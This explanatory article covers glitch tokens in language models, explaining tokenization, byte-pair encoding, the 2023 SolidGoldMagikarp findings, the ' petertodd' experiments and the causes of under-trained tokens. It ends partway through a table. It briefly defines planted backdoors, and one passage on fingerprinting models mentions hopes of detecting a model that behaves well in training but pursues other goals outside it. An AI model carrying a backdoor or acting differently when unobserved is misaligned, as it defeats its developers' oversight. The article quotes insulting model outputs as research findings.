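# Glitch tokens and other rare inputs that make language models behave strangely

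## How text reaches a language model

A glitch token is a unit of text that makes a language model fail at something as simple as repeating it. The best-known example emerged in early 2023, when people asked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a space in front) and it answered "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) published this result in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, along with a long list of other strings that caused similar failures in OpenAI's models. SolidGoldMagikarp is a Reddit username and has nothing to do with distribution. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, nobody there chose that answer or trained the model to give it.

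Glitch tokens are one kind of rare input that makes a language model behave differently than it does on ordinary text. Some other such inputs consist of common tokens in an order that almost nobody would type. This section follows a sentence from the keyboard to the model's answer to explain how such behavior can happen.

### From characters to tokens

A language model computes with numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first converts the text into numbers. It cuts the text into tokens, each of which is an entry in a fixed list called the vocabulary, and gives the model only each token's position in that list.

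The tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the OpenAI models that came before ChatGPT, splits the 42-character sentence "Please repeat the string SolidGoldMagikarp" into five tokens: "Please", " repeat", " the", " string" and " SolidGoldMagikarp". The last token starts with a space because the tokenizer usually groups a space with the word after it. These models have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, in which " SolidGoldMagikarp" is number 43,453. The model receives only that number, with no information about the string's letters or capitals, or that it contains "Gold".

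Small changes in a text can change how a tokenizer splits it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of "anyhow". The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o treats the word as one token after a space, but splits it into "Any" and "how" when it is capitalized at the start of a sentence.

Jurafsky and Martin point out that a list of words is never complete, since every larger collection of text brings new ones, and that Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words. Single characters would solve both problems, but they are such small units that every text becomes long. The usual compromise is to keep common words whole and build rare ones from smaller pieces. An obscure username should therefore be split into pieces, but this one got its own entry because of how the list of units is made.

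### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to splitting words. The procedure starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It counts every pair of neighboring symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, adds that symbol to the vocabulary, and counts again. The only setting the designer chooses is the number of merges.

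The sample code of Sennrich and colleagues runs on a toy corpus of four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. A dot marks the end of a word. In the first round "e" and "s" stand side by side six times in "newest" and three times in "widest", which makes nine. The pairs "s t" and "t ·" also reach nine, and the tie goes to the pair that comes first. "w e" comes close with eight. The first eight merges run like this:

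| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· |

By now "newest" is a single token, while the rarer "widest" still consists of "w", "i", "d" and "est·". To split new text into tokens, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. For example, "lowest" does not occur in the corpus, but the tokenizer splits it into "low" and "est·".

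As Jurafsky and Martin note, a tokenizer's vocabulary depends on how often strings appear in its own training corpus, not in the text it later splits into tokens. Developers usually fix the vocabulary before they train the model, and often build it from different data. This matters for glitch tokens because a string can be frequent enough in the tokenizer's corpus to get its own token, yet hardly appear in the model's training data.

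A merge also never removes tokens from the vocabulary. After the third merge, "es" and "est" are still there, although every instance of them in the toy corpus is now part of "est·". In a large corpus, most such leftovers are still used in other words, but some are not. Sennrich and colleagues found one in their own data, "safeguar", every occurrence of which had been merged into "safeguard". In a footnote, they reported that no such symbol had appeared in their test text and suggested an easy fix.

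Real tokenizers run tens of thousands of merges or more to build vocabularies of 50,000 to 200,000 entries. They also usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, rather than from letters, as in the toy example. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a tokenizer that includes all of them can represent any input, even an emoji or a script that never appeared in its corpus.

### From tokens to the next token

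Inside the model, the number 43,453 selects a row in a table. The row is the token's *input embedding*, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2) that represents the token from here on. The rows start out random, and training adjusts them. Rumbelow and Watkins found that the embeddings of tokens with related meanings tend to end up close together.

The five embeddings of the example sentence then pass through a stack of layers. Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of network in which every layer does two things. An attention step mixes some information from earlier positions into each position, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately. The stack's output at the last position is the model's final state, a vector that contains information from the whole sentence.

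To turn this vector into a prediction, the model compares it with a second table, which also has one row per vocabulary entry. These rows are the *output embeddings*. If h is the final state and u_i the output embedding of token i, the token's score is the dot product z_i = h · u_i: multiply the two lists number by number and add up. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

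p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. T is the *temperature*, which the user or the operator can set. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At temperature 0.5, the first token's probability would rise to 87 percent and the last one's would fall below 2 percent. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the program takes the token with the highest score. The same prompt should then give the same answer every time. In practice, tiny rounding errors can change which token scores highest when two scores are nearly equal, and Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that this was why some glitch tokens produced varying answers at temperature 0.

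The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole computation again to choose the next one. It produced ChatGPT's answer this way, one token at a time. Where the repetition should have begun, it chose the first piece of "distribute" instead of entry 43,453.

### One table or two

To repeat a token, the model therefore has to read it through its input embedding table and write it through its output embedding table, and either step can go wrong.

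The two tables have the same shape, and some developers use a single matrix for both, in which case the embeddings are called *tied*. Tying saves memory. For a vocabulary of 100,000 entries with 4,096 numbers each, *Tokenizers* counts about 820 million parameters in the two tables together, and tying would halve that. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) lists GPT-2 as tied and GPT-J, an independent open model with the same tokenizer, as untied. OpenAI has not released GPT-3's weights. One commenter under *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* believed that its embeddings were untied too, but this is unconfirmed.

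Training treats the two tables differently. The model predicts the next token throughout an enormous amount of text, and after each batch an optimizer adjusts the model's numbers slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. An input embedding gets a correction from the text only when its token appears there. Every output embedding gets one at every step, because every score enters the denominator of the softmax, so lowering the wrong tokens' scores raises the right token's probability. If a token never occurs, its input embedding therefore stays near its random starting value or, as Land and Bartolo explain, shrinks where developers apply weight decay, a steady pull on the model's numbers towards zero. Its output embedding moves with those of all the other absent tokens in a direction that makes them very improbable. In a tied model, both effects apply to the same row.

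### Base models and assistants

Training on next-token prediction alone produces a *base model*, which only continues text. Given "Please repeat the string SolidGoldMagikarp", a base model may well continue with another similar request or the rest of a software manual, because such text often follows a line like this. An *assistant* such as ChatGPT is a base model that has been trained further, typically on sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers. The software around it puts each message in a template with markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. The assistant still generates its reply by extending this text one token at a time.

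Further training normally doesn't change the tokenizer, so a token that rarely appeared in the base model's training data remains in the assistant's vocabulary. An assistant that answers "distribute" when asked to repeat a different string has plainly failed, but a base model that doesn't repeat the string may only have continued the text in another reasonable way. Land and Bartolo, whose sample included many base models, therefore wrote highly repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next, and checked whether the suspect token's probability stayed below 1 percent.

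### Behaviors and causes

A token is a glitch token for a given model if the model fails at simple tasks with it, such as repeating it. Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* likewise uses the term for any token or string that triggers strange behavior, such as " Nameeee", which two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek interpreted sometimes as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression.

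An under-trained token is one that occurred rarely or never in the model's training text, regardless of how the model responds to it. Land and Bartolo reserve "untrained" for tokens that show clear signs of never having occurred there. The literature does not always separate under-trained tokens from glitch tokens, and Land and Bartolo's own abstract describes glitch tokens as nearly or entirely absent from training. The two sets often overlap but are not the same, and defining them as the same would assume a link between under-training and strange behavior that needs evidence.

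Some tokens fail without being under-trained. Many models have a special marker that opens every text. It is never the right next token, so the model learns not to produce it. Land and Bartolo found an extreme case in AI21's Jamba model, where such a marker had clearly been present in training but never reached a probability much above one in a hundred million. A milder case is "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website", though Rumbelow and Watkins could easily get it to produce the fragment in other ways. They called such tokens "merely confused", and a bias toward a familiar word is a likelier cause here than under-training.

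A token's frequency in training also doesn't fully determine how a model will behave. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) compares versions of Meta's Llama 2 that differ in size but share a tokenizer and training data. Each token was equally rare for all of them, yet they had only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, an overlap of about 34 percent. Some of the difference may be noise in the test, but it seems unlikely that rarity alone determines which tokens fail. Whether a token counts as a glitch token depends on the model and the test. Even " SolidGoldMagikarp" met Land and Bartolo's 1 percent criterion in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer.

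A *rare-input conditional* is a behavior that a model shows on some rare input but not on ordinary text. The input may be one strange token or an unusual sequence of common ones. The behavior is a *planted backdoor* if someone trained it into the model on purpose, for example by adding documents to the training data that pair a secret phrase with a chosen response. It is *unplanted* if it came out of ordinary training and nobody intended either the trigger or the response.

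All the evidence suggests that the answer "distribute" was an unplanted rare-input conditional. Calling it unplanted is partly a claim about what people intended, which can't be determined just by watching the model respond to a trigger. To determine that, one has to know where the tokenizer's text and the model's training text came from, and what the developers did with them.

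## The 2023 discovery in GPT-2 and GPT-3

In January 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins were at SERI-MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. They came across these tokens while developing a way to search for the prompt that makes a language model most likely to produce a chosen word. Their method adjusts the input embeddings step by step to raise that word's probability. Most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any token, so the method also has to keep the embeddings close to points that do. They thought this was only possible because tokens with related meanings lie near each other, which they had seen by sorting the tokens into clusters.

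### Odd strings near the center

Rumbelow and Watkins used k-means clustering, which divides a set of points into a chosen number of groups. The algorithm places a center for each group, assigns every point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Many of the groups made sense. To see what a group was about, they looked up the token closest to its center, where one would expect a typical member, but they kept getting the same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". These had no visible connection with the group and usually didn't belong to it.

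Many of these tokens lie close to the *centroid* of the whole vocabulary, the average of all 50,257 embeddings. The researchers had first guessed, wrongly, that the tokens lay closest to the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero. In GPT-J, a typical token is about 1.0 away from the centroid, while " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 away, the fifth closest of all. A point in the middle of the whole cloud is probably also fairly near the middle of many clusters, which may help explain why the same tokens kept coming up.

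*SolidGoldMagikarp II*, a technical follow-up by Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), reported that the pattern doesn't hold in every model. Distance from the centroid was therefore useful for finding weird tokens, but it can't define them. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, the pattern is reversed. Common words such as " It" and " There" lie closest to the centroid, and the odd strings tend to lie farthest away. In the smallest GPT-2, many odd strings are near the centroid, but "inventoryQuantity" and "soDeliveryDate", which also ended up on the list of weird tokens, are among the farthest.

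Rumbelow and Watkins googled some of the strings, found nothing substantial, and asked ChatGPT about them instead, which is how they got the answer "distribute".

### From 50,257 tokens to a list of 141

ChatGPT was hard to experiment on because users couldn't set its temperature and OpenAI kept changing the model. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore switched to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and set the temperature to 0. They wrote twelve versions of the request "Please can you repeat back the string … to me?", which differed only slightly in wording and in the quotation marks.

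They then searched the entire vocabulary:

1. They put each of the 50,257 tokens into a "please repeat" prompt and ran it on davinci-instruct-beta. A program compared the answers with the tokens and ignored differences in capitals and quotation marks. This cleared all but a few thousand.
2. They grouped the remaining suspects into lists of 50 and asked ChatGPT to repeat each list as accurately as possible. After this, 374 tokens were left.
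3. They divided these by hand into about 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones.

The merely confused tokens include "bsite", which came back as "website". ChatGPT likewise turned "ignty" into "sovereignty" and "ysics" into "physics". These errors are easy to explain because each completes a familiar word, but there is no similar link between " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins reserved the label "truly weird" for tokens that caused ChatGPT to stall or make something up, or that drew an insulting, sinister or bizarre answer from davinci-instruct-beta.

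Their published list later grew to 141 entries. They didn't regard it as definitive, and they wrote that the category had no clear boundary. Two tokens, " Leilan" and "aterasu", appear both on this list and on the list of 241 merely confused ones. Tokens that davinci-instruct-beta repeated correctly in the first step were never tested on ChatGPT, so the search could miss some that ChatGPT would have failed on. The 133 tokens are therefore the ones that a single procedure, with human judgment at the last step, found in two models in early 2023.

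### What the models answered

On ChatGPT, most of the glitch tokens made the answer break off where the string should have appeared. Only a handful produced a wrong word or number instead. ChatGPT wrote " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as "reception". It wrote " Smartstocks" as "Followers" at first and as "406" a couple of weeks later, and after that its answers broke off at this token too.

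The answers from davinci-instruct-beta were much more varied:

| Type of response | Token in the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | various | "I can't hear you." |
| A wrong word | " DevOnline" | "dog" |
| A wrong word | " Skydragon" | "Dragons" |
| Another glitch token | "EStreamFrame" | "SpaceEngineers" |
| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| Spelling out something else | "oreAndOnline" | "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" |
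| Varying answers at temperature 0 | " guiActiveUn" | "You are not a robot." or "You are a banana." |

Some of the wrong words have a loose connection to the string, as "Dragons" does to " Skydragon", while others have no known connection. The same prompt can also produce different types of response. When Rumbelow and Watkins reran the "StreamerBot" prompt, still at temperature 0, it often produced an evasion instead of the insult. The two answers to " guiActiveUn" came up about equally often.

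This table lists striking examples and doesn't show how common each type was. Rumbelow and Watkins tested 133 tokens with twelve prompts each, often several times, so they had many thousands of completions to choose from. They published the results for their first 73 tokens but didn't count the answers by type. They also rarely ran a prompt more than 15 times, so they could easily have missed an answer that came up once in fifty runs.

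Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15 percent of the completions contained " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer", as in "You said 'newcom'". This is an ordinary token that the models repeat without trouble. "slaught", "senal" and "volunte" turned up in the same way, though far less often. GPT-2 and GPT-J showed no such preference for " newcom". Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the token had a special position among GPT-3's embeddings, but they couldn't check because OpenAI had not published them. The same obstacle applies to the main finding, since they had spotted the odd strings in the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, but the insults came from a GPT-3 model.

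### A tentative explanation and a sudden fix

Many of the strings look as if they came from online shops, game logs and Reddit threads. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI had included such pages in the text it used to build the tokenizer, but not in the more carefully selected text it used to train the models. The models would then have been trained very little on these tokens and, as they put it, wouldn't "know what to do" with them. They called this a possible and partial explanation, and they had no good argument for why it should place the tokens near the centroid. The explanation has held up fairly well. Lao Mein later counted tokens in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, and reported in *Glitch Token Catalog* that most of the documented glitch tokens were rare there.

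On 14 February 2023, nine days after the first post, ChatGPT stopped failing on these tokens and could repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that OpenAI appeared to have patched it. In *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024), Watkins argued instead that OpenAI had probably just replaced the model behind ChatGPT with one that used a newer vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Most of the old strings have no entry in that vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits them into ordinary pieces. If he is right, OpenAI may have fixed the problem in ChatGPT unintentionally. Watkins inferred the replacement from the timing and the change in behavior, not from any statement by OpenAI.

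The change didn't remove every case. In June 2023, GPT-4 still read the string " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" (Willison, 2023). The string still had its own token.

### A repetition test on open models

GPT-2 and GPT-J are base models, so a failure to obey "please repeat" means little for them. For the technical post, Rumbelow and Watkins therefore used a prompt that a base model can continue. It consisted of three lines in which a string was followed by an arrow and the same string again, and a fourth line that stopped after the arrow. They ran this with 85 anomalous tokens, and for comparison with 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits:

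| Model | Anomalous tokens repeated | English words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

This is much better evidence than the collection of odd answers, because it has a fixed task, a count and a baseline. The nonsense strings are the most useful comparison, because GPT-J copied all 100 even though it had presumably never seen most of them either. Unfamiliar text therefore causes trouble when it is encoded as a single token, but not when the tokenizer can build it from familiar tokens.

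The result for GPT-2 XL is harder to explain. The model repeated half of the anomalous tokens, while the much larger GPT-J repeated a fifth. Rumbelow and Watkins wondered whether being near the centroid makes a token harder to repeat, since GPT-2 XL is the only one of the three models in which these tokens lie far from it. A commenter pointed out that GPT-J has separate input and output embeddings, which might make rare tokens harder to produce. But GPT-2 small uses one table for both and did no better than GPT-J, so separate embeddings can't be the whole reason. Three models that also differ in size and training are too few to decide between these explanations.

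### Telling related models apart

Four days after the first post, the pseudonymous researchers janus and jdp published *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*, which used the tokens to identify the base models behind Instruct models. They reasoned that a token the model never saw in training keeps an embedding close to its random starting value, which may by chance resemble the embedding of a real word. Two models derived from the same base model should therefore make the same mistake when given that token, while unrelated models should make different ones.

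At the time, OpenAI offered several GPT-3 base models and a range of "instruct" models derived from them, but didn't always say which came from which. The researchers asked each instruct model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", in some cases with the beginning of an answer already supplied, and noted a token that it strongly favored next. They then looked up the probability that each base model gave to the same token after the same prompt:

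| Instruct model | Favored token | Probability | Highest base model | Second-highest base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | "Re" | 24% | ada, 0.30% | davinci, 0.20% |
| text-babbage-001 | "An" | 65% | babbage, 0.46% | code-davinci-002, 0.19% |
| text-curie-001 | "Go" | 12% | curie, 2.8% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| text-davinci-002 | "dis" | 99.99% | code-davinci-002, 32% | davinci, 0.04% |
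| text-davinci-003 | "dist" | 99.8% | code-davinci-002, 33% | ada, 0.06% |
| text-davinci-001 | "inc" | 67% | babbage, 0.016% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | "e" | 23% | babbage, 0.07% | davinci, 0.06% |

The matches for text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are convincing, because the top base model's probability is hundreds of times higher than the next one's. The evidence for text-babbage-001 is weaker, since a lead by a factor of only 2.5 counted as a match. The lead for text-davinci-001 is just as large, but janus and jdp concluded that no base model fitted. All the probabilities for that model are much lower, which is a reason for caution, but the similar names probably also made the weaker matches look right. The post gives figures for only one glitch token and none for ordinary tokens, though it reports similar results with other glitch tokens.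 One commenter asked for the method's error rate to be measured on models whose origin is known.

The two code-davinci-002 rows matter most for explaining how glitch behavior arises. This base model was already known to be the parent of text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT. After the prompt, it gave roughly a third of its probability to the start of "disperse" and another third to the start of "distribute". Further training made "disperse" nearly certain in text-davinci-002 and "distribute" nearly certain in text-davinci-003. ChatGPT also produced "distribute". The wrong words were therefore already likely before assistant training, which only made each later model produce one of them consistently.

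A reader of the technical post asked text-davinci-003 for words associated with " SolidGoldMagikarp", and the list began "Disperse, Allocate, Circulate, Divide". The model seems to have treated the token as a word meaning something like "distribute", as well as having trouble writing it.

jdp hoped that odd inputs could reveal, early in training, whether a model was becoming one that behaves well in training but pursues something else outside it. Developers could then stop and start again from a different random seed. A commenter replied that the experiment had distinguished models by differences in their starting values, which might be meaningless. A useful detector would have to ignore those differences and pick up only the dangerous ones, and nobody had shown that this was possible.

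### The " petertodd" posts

Watkins then spent much of 2023 on a single token, " petertodd". According to the third post in the original series, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, it is almost certainly the username of Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer. Another token, " gmaxwell", is the username of fellow developer Greg Maxwell, who described himself in the comments as "apparently one of the GPT3 basilisks".

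Watkins's interest began by accident, as he describes in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (2023). He had already tried many combinations of token and prompt, but all his prompts had been polite, so he added "immediately" to his request that the model repeat a name. The next token on his list happened to be " petertodd". The model replied, in capital letters joined by hyphens, that nothing is fair in this world of madness. This reply appeared in only about half of the runs, and in the rest the model repeated the letter N many times. Adding "immediately" produced nothing remarkable with any other glitch token.

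Watkins's later work includes both careful counts and hand-picked quotations, and the counts deserve much more trust. For the best of them, he put the same question to text-davinci-003, typically 250 times, about " petertodd" and two controls: the invented name "petertogg" and " gmaxwell". When he asked what you get if you cross the name with language, about 35 percent of the answers for " petertodd" mentioned AI, against 4 percent for "petertogg" and 6 percent for " gmaxwell". When he asked what would happen if it steered human civilization, almost 60 percent of the answers for " petertodd" mentioned AI or algorithms, and almost a quarter named Ultron, a robot villain from Marvel comics. For both controls, about 4 percent mentioned AI and none mentioned Ultron. Differences that large aren't chance. In this model, the token made text about powerful AI systems more likely, and being a Bitcoin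 developer's username can't explain that, because " gmaxwell" is one too.

Watkins also asked text-davinci-003 for 2,000 poems about " petertodd". Of these, 1,042 mentioned " Leilan", a character from the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons whose name is also a glitch token. Only 12, or 0.6 percent, mentioned " petertodd" (the post misprints the figure as 6 percent). The substitution persisted when he later repeated the test with 4,608 variants of the request, made by combining 96 phrasings with 48 kinds of text, from limericks to obituaries. " Skydragon" and " Leilan" were by far the most likely replacements, each with an average share of about 22 percent among the five top-scoring tokens.

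Other counts are harder to interpret. When Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta which Bible character was most closely related to " petertodd", 75 of 250 answers were Satan, and another 26 were the Devil or Lucifer. For Doctor Who, 151 were the Master, the hero's archenemy. The post includes no control for these questions, so it's unclear how much of the result comes from the token rather than the question. The answers also depended on the model. In text-davinci-003, they were typically the biblical priest Melchizedek and C-3PO from Star Wars, neither of whom is a villain.

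The long, menacing passages for which " petertodd" became known are weaker evidence still. Watkins selected many of them from large numbers of completions, and he sometimes reused selected text in new prompts. In one case, he added two strange lines from a completion to the prompt, which reliably produced what he called "psychotic malevolence". For a later project, he generated more than 6,000 pages of interviews with " Leilan" as a goddess. The opening prompt already included the claim that researchers linked her with lunar goddesses and compassion, so it's unsurprising that the answers fit that description.

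One reader of the technical post tested how much a prompt like this shapes the answer by itself. He gave text-davinci-003 a list of glitch tokens, described it as the coded language of some unknown thing, and asked how that thing might describe itself. The answer began "I am a powerful being". At another reader's suggestion, he ran the prompt again without any tokens and got a similar answer, beginning "I am a sentient being", so the tokens had contributed very little.

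Watkins suggested that GPT-3 had learned a few archetypes from human culture, such as a trickster and a mother goddess, and that the embeddings of " petertodd" and " Leilan" had happened to end up near them. He called the hypothesis vague. His posts also include a more ordinary explanation for part of the pattern. Tell Leilan is an archaeological site in Syria, in a region where people once worshipped the goddess Ishtar, and GPT-3's training data may well have included texts about it. On this explanation, the model had learned a little about " Leilan" from a small, unrepresentative set of texts.

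### Models that no longer exist

When OpenAI announced it would retire the GPT-3 models, Watkins went back to record his best-known results on video, partly because someone online had suggested he and Rumbelow had made them up. He found that davinci-instruct-beta had changed. In early 2023, asking it to repeat "?????-?????-" had produced "You're a fucking idiot." every time. By the end of the year, Watkins reported, the insult came up in about 3 percent of runs. Otherwise the model repeated the string correctly, which he had believed it couldn't do. He didn't know what OpenAI had altered, though the scores of the competing tokens suggested the change was small.

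OpenAI shut down the GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, so nobody outside the company can rerun the experiments on davinci-instruct-beta or text-davinci-003, or add the missing controls. GPT-2 and GPT-J are still freely available, and anyone can repeat the clustering and the copying test on them. In Watkins's experience, however, these models don't reliably show the stranger behavior that made the tokens famous.

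## How a vocabulary entry ends up almost absent from training

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that OpenAI had built GPT-2's vocabulary from pages that it then left out of the model's training text. A token can end up under-trained in several other ways, because the model learns about a token only if the tokenizer produces it from the training text.

### Usernames, game logs and shop pages

Most of GPT-2's odd strings come from places that repeat the same text mechanically. Rumbelow and Watkins searched the web for them and traced " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", " Smartstocks" and " davidjl" to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together. The most active members' usernames appeared there repeatedly, including in a chart of the top counters.

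Computer games are another large source. Ten of the strings come from files of the space simulator Kerbal Space Program, and "ForgeModLoader" comes from Minecraft logs. " Skydragon", " Mechdragon" and " Leilan" are names from Puzzle & Dragons. Three tokens for the Japanese word for "thirty-one" probably come from the same game, which ran a promotion with the ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", "isSpecialOrderable" and "quickShip" come from the code of online shops, which repeats them on every product page.

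BPE counts how often a pair of symbols occurs, but not how many people wrote it or how many websites it appears on. A log file that contains the same name 10,000 times therefore counts as much as 10,000 people who each use a word once. Nobody seems to have found a source for "?????-?????-", the string that made davinci-instruct-beta swear at Watkins.

These origins explain how the strings got their tokens, but not what OpenAI did with the pages afterwards. OpenAI has published neither the text it used to build the tokenizer nor the text it used to train GPT-2.

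### One document can be enough

The evidence is much better for StarCoder2, a family of open models for programming, because its developers published the text they used to build the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo searched that text for some of the under-trained tokens and traced several to single documents. One file demonstrates how long a Java variable name can be by repeating "Loremipumdolorsitamet" and more run-together placeholder Latin. Another contains encoded data and produced random-looking tokens such as "BjKPZFq". A third lists solutions to a Wordle game sorted by dialect and produced "Ostschwizertütsch", a word for a variety of Swiss German.

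*From Where Words Come* (Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov, 2026) reconstructs the last merges behind one of the placeholder tokens. The token's text has a typo, "ipum" for "ipsum", so even another program that used the same filler phrase would be unlikely to contain it. All the pieces BPE merged to build the token are still in the vocabulary, so one repetitive file can take up a whole series of entries. Many of these pieces are also under-trained.

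Chizhov and colleagues found that a single repository (project folder) can add entries to the vocabulary well before the end of the merge list, where counts are low and one file can make the difference. They ran ordinary BPE on 36,052 code files in 18 programming languages and recorded how many repositories each merge occurred in. The first 5,000 merges included "FHIR" and "PHPFHIR", which appeared in only one PHP project, and "chordie", from a repository called guitartools.

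Which strings cause trouble depends on the corpus. In StarCoder2, 44 percent of the tokens that looked least trained were all or part of a variable or function name. In Qwen2.5 Coder, whose vocabulary is three times as large and covers many more human languages, 93 percent contained non-Latin characters.

### Fragments left behind by merges

A vocabulary also contains pieces of longer tokens, such as "safeguar" in the data of Sennrich and colleagues. GPT-2's tokens are numbered in the order in which BPE created them, and " TheNitrome" is number 42,089, directly before " TheNitromeFan" at 42,090. One would expect this if "Fan" followed almost every " TheNitrome" in the corpus. BPE merges the most frequent pair at each step. Once it had created " TheNitrome", the pair " TheNitrome" + "Fan" was nearly as frequent as the pair it had just merged, so BPE merged that pair next. After that, the tokenizer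 could produce " TheNitrome" only where something other than "Fan" followed.

When a token that is usually absorbed into longer ones does appear on its own, the text often contains a mistake. GPT-2 has a token for " practition" as well as for " practitioner" and " practitioners". In OpenWebText, the public imitation of GPT-2's training text, " practition" appears only 13 times, mostly in misspellings and in words broken up by a stray space or hyphen. For example, the tokenizer splits the misspelling " practitionerr" into " practition" and "err" because the merge that makes "err" comes much earlier in its list than the one that makes " practitioner", so it joins those letters first.

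Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, counted leftovers of this kind in six current tokenizers. They ran each tokenizer over a large collection of English web pages and calculated a ratio for every token:

R = F1 / (F1 + F2)

F1 is how often the token appears by itself in the finished text, and F2 is how often it is merged into longer tokens. Useful pieces such as "re", which occurs inside many different words, can also have a low ratio of F1 to F2. A token therefore counted as a leftover only if it also had nearly the same few neighbors every time on at least one side. " includ" meets this condition because hardly anything can follow it except "e", "es", "ed" or "ing".

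By this test, leftovers make up about 4 percent of the plain Latin-script entries in the tokenizer of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, 5 percent in Qwen's, 8 percent in GPT-4o's and 10 percent in Gemma 3's. Sun and colleagues used different cutoffs for different types of tokenizer, so these figures don't give a reliable ranking. The problem also occurs in Chinese. Qwen's vocabulary has an entry for the idiom 莫名其妙 ("confusing"), and the entry numbered just before it is the idiom's first three characters, which mean nothing by themselves.

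Most leftovers are probably not glitch tokens. The ratio is relative, so a leftover from a very common word may still have occurred many times in training. Sun and colleagues also measured only a small amount of damage. In 10,000 quiz questions, they introduced errors that forced the tokenizer to use a leftover, such as "asssembly", which becomes "ass" + "sembly". The errors lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.8 points out of 100. They then changed the tokenizer so that it breaks up every leftover and recombines the pieces, which turns " democr" + "atically" into " democratic" + "ally". With that tokenizer, and without retraining the model, the errors lowered the score by only 0.8 points.

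### Unused bytes, reserved entries and unreachable tokens

Some entries were very unlikely to appear in training, whatever data was used. Computers store most text in UTF-8, which represents each character as one to four bytes. Of the 256 possible byte values, 13 never occur in valid UTF-8, so a tokenizer with a token for every byte has 13 tokens that it never uses for valid text. Land and Bartolo found that the tokenizers of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral also have byte tokens for ordinary letters and digits. Those characters already have other tokens, so the tokenizer never uses the byte versions.

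Developers also reserve entries so they can add new control markers later without changing the vocabulary. Jamba has 1,542 untrained entries of this kind. In other models, some markers seem to have occurred in training even though they should be untrained, probably because programming guides include them as plain text and some tokenizers convert that text into actual control markers.

An *unreachable* token is one that the tokenizer never produces from any text. Land and Bartolo found these by converting each token to text, tokenizing that text again, and checking whether the same token came back. Most were caused by mistakes in the tokenizer's setup or by conflicts between learned tokens and ones added by hand. For example, Cohere's Command R models had more than 1,400 unreachable hand-added emoji, whose embeddings showed no sign of training. Unreachable tokens waste space, but they can't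 explain the strange answers people got from ChatGPT, because nobody can produce such a token by typing.

Inconsistent data cleaning can have a similar effect on tokens that users do type. In GPT-2, almost all control characters, including the tab, look untrained. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI removed them from the training text, although users can still paste them into a prompt. The vocabulary of the Chinese model Yi contains "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Programmers write a line break as a backslash followed by "n", so these tokens may come from tokenizer data in which a program had dropped the backslash but kept the "n".

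### The same vocabulary with different training data

Several models share a tokenizer, so one can compare the effects of different training data on the same vocabulary. For each model, Land and Bartolo used the embeddings to select the 2 percent of tokens that looked least trained. They then ran their repetition prompts on these tokens and confirmed those that met the 1 percent criterion.

| Tokenizer | Model | Tokens tested | Tokens confirmed |
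|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 999 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 993 | 14 |
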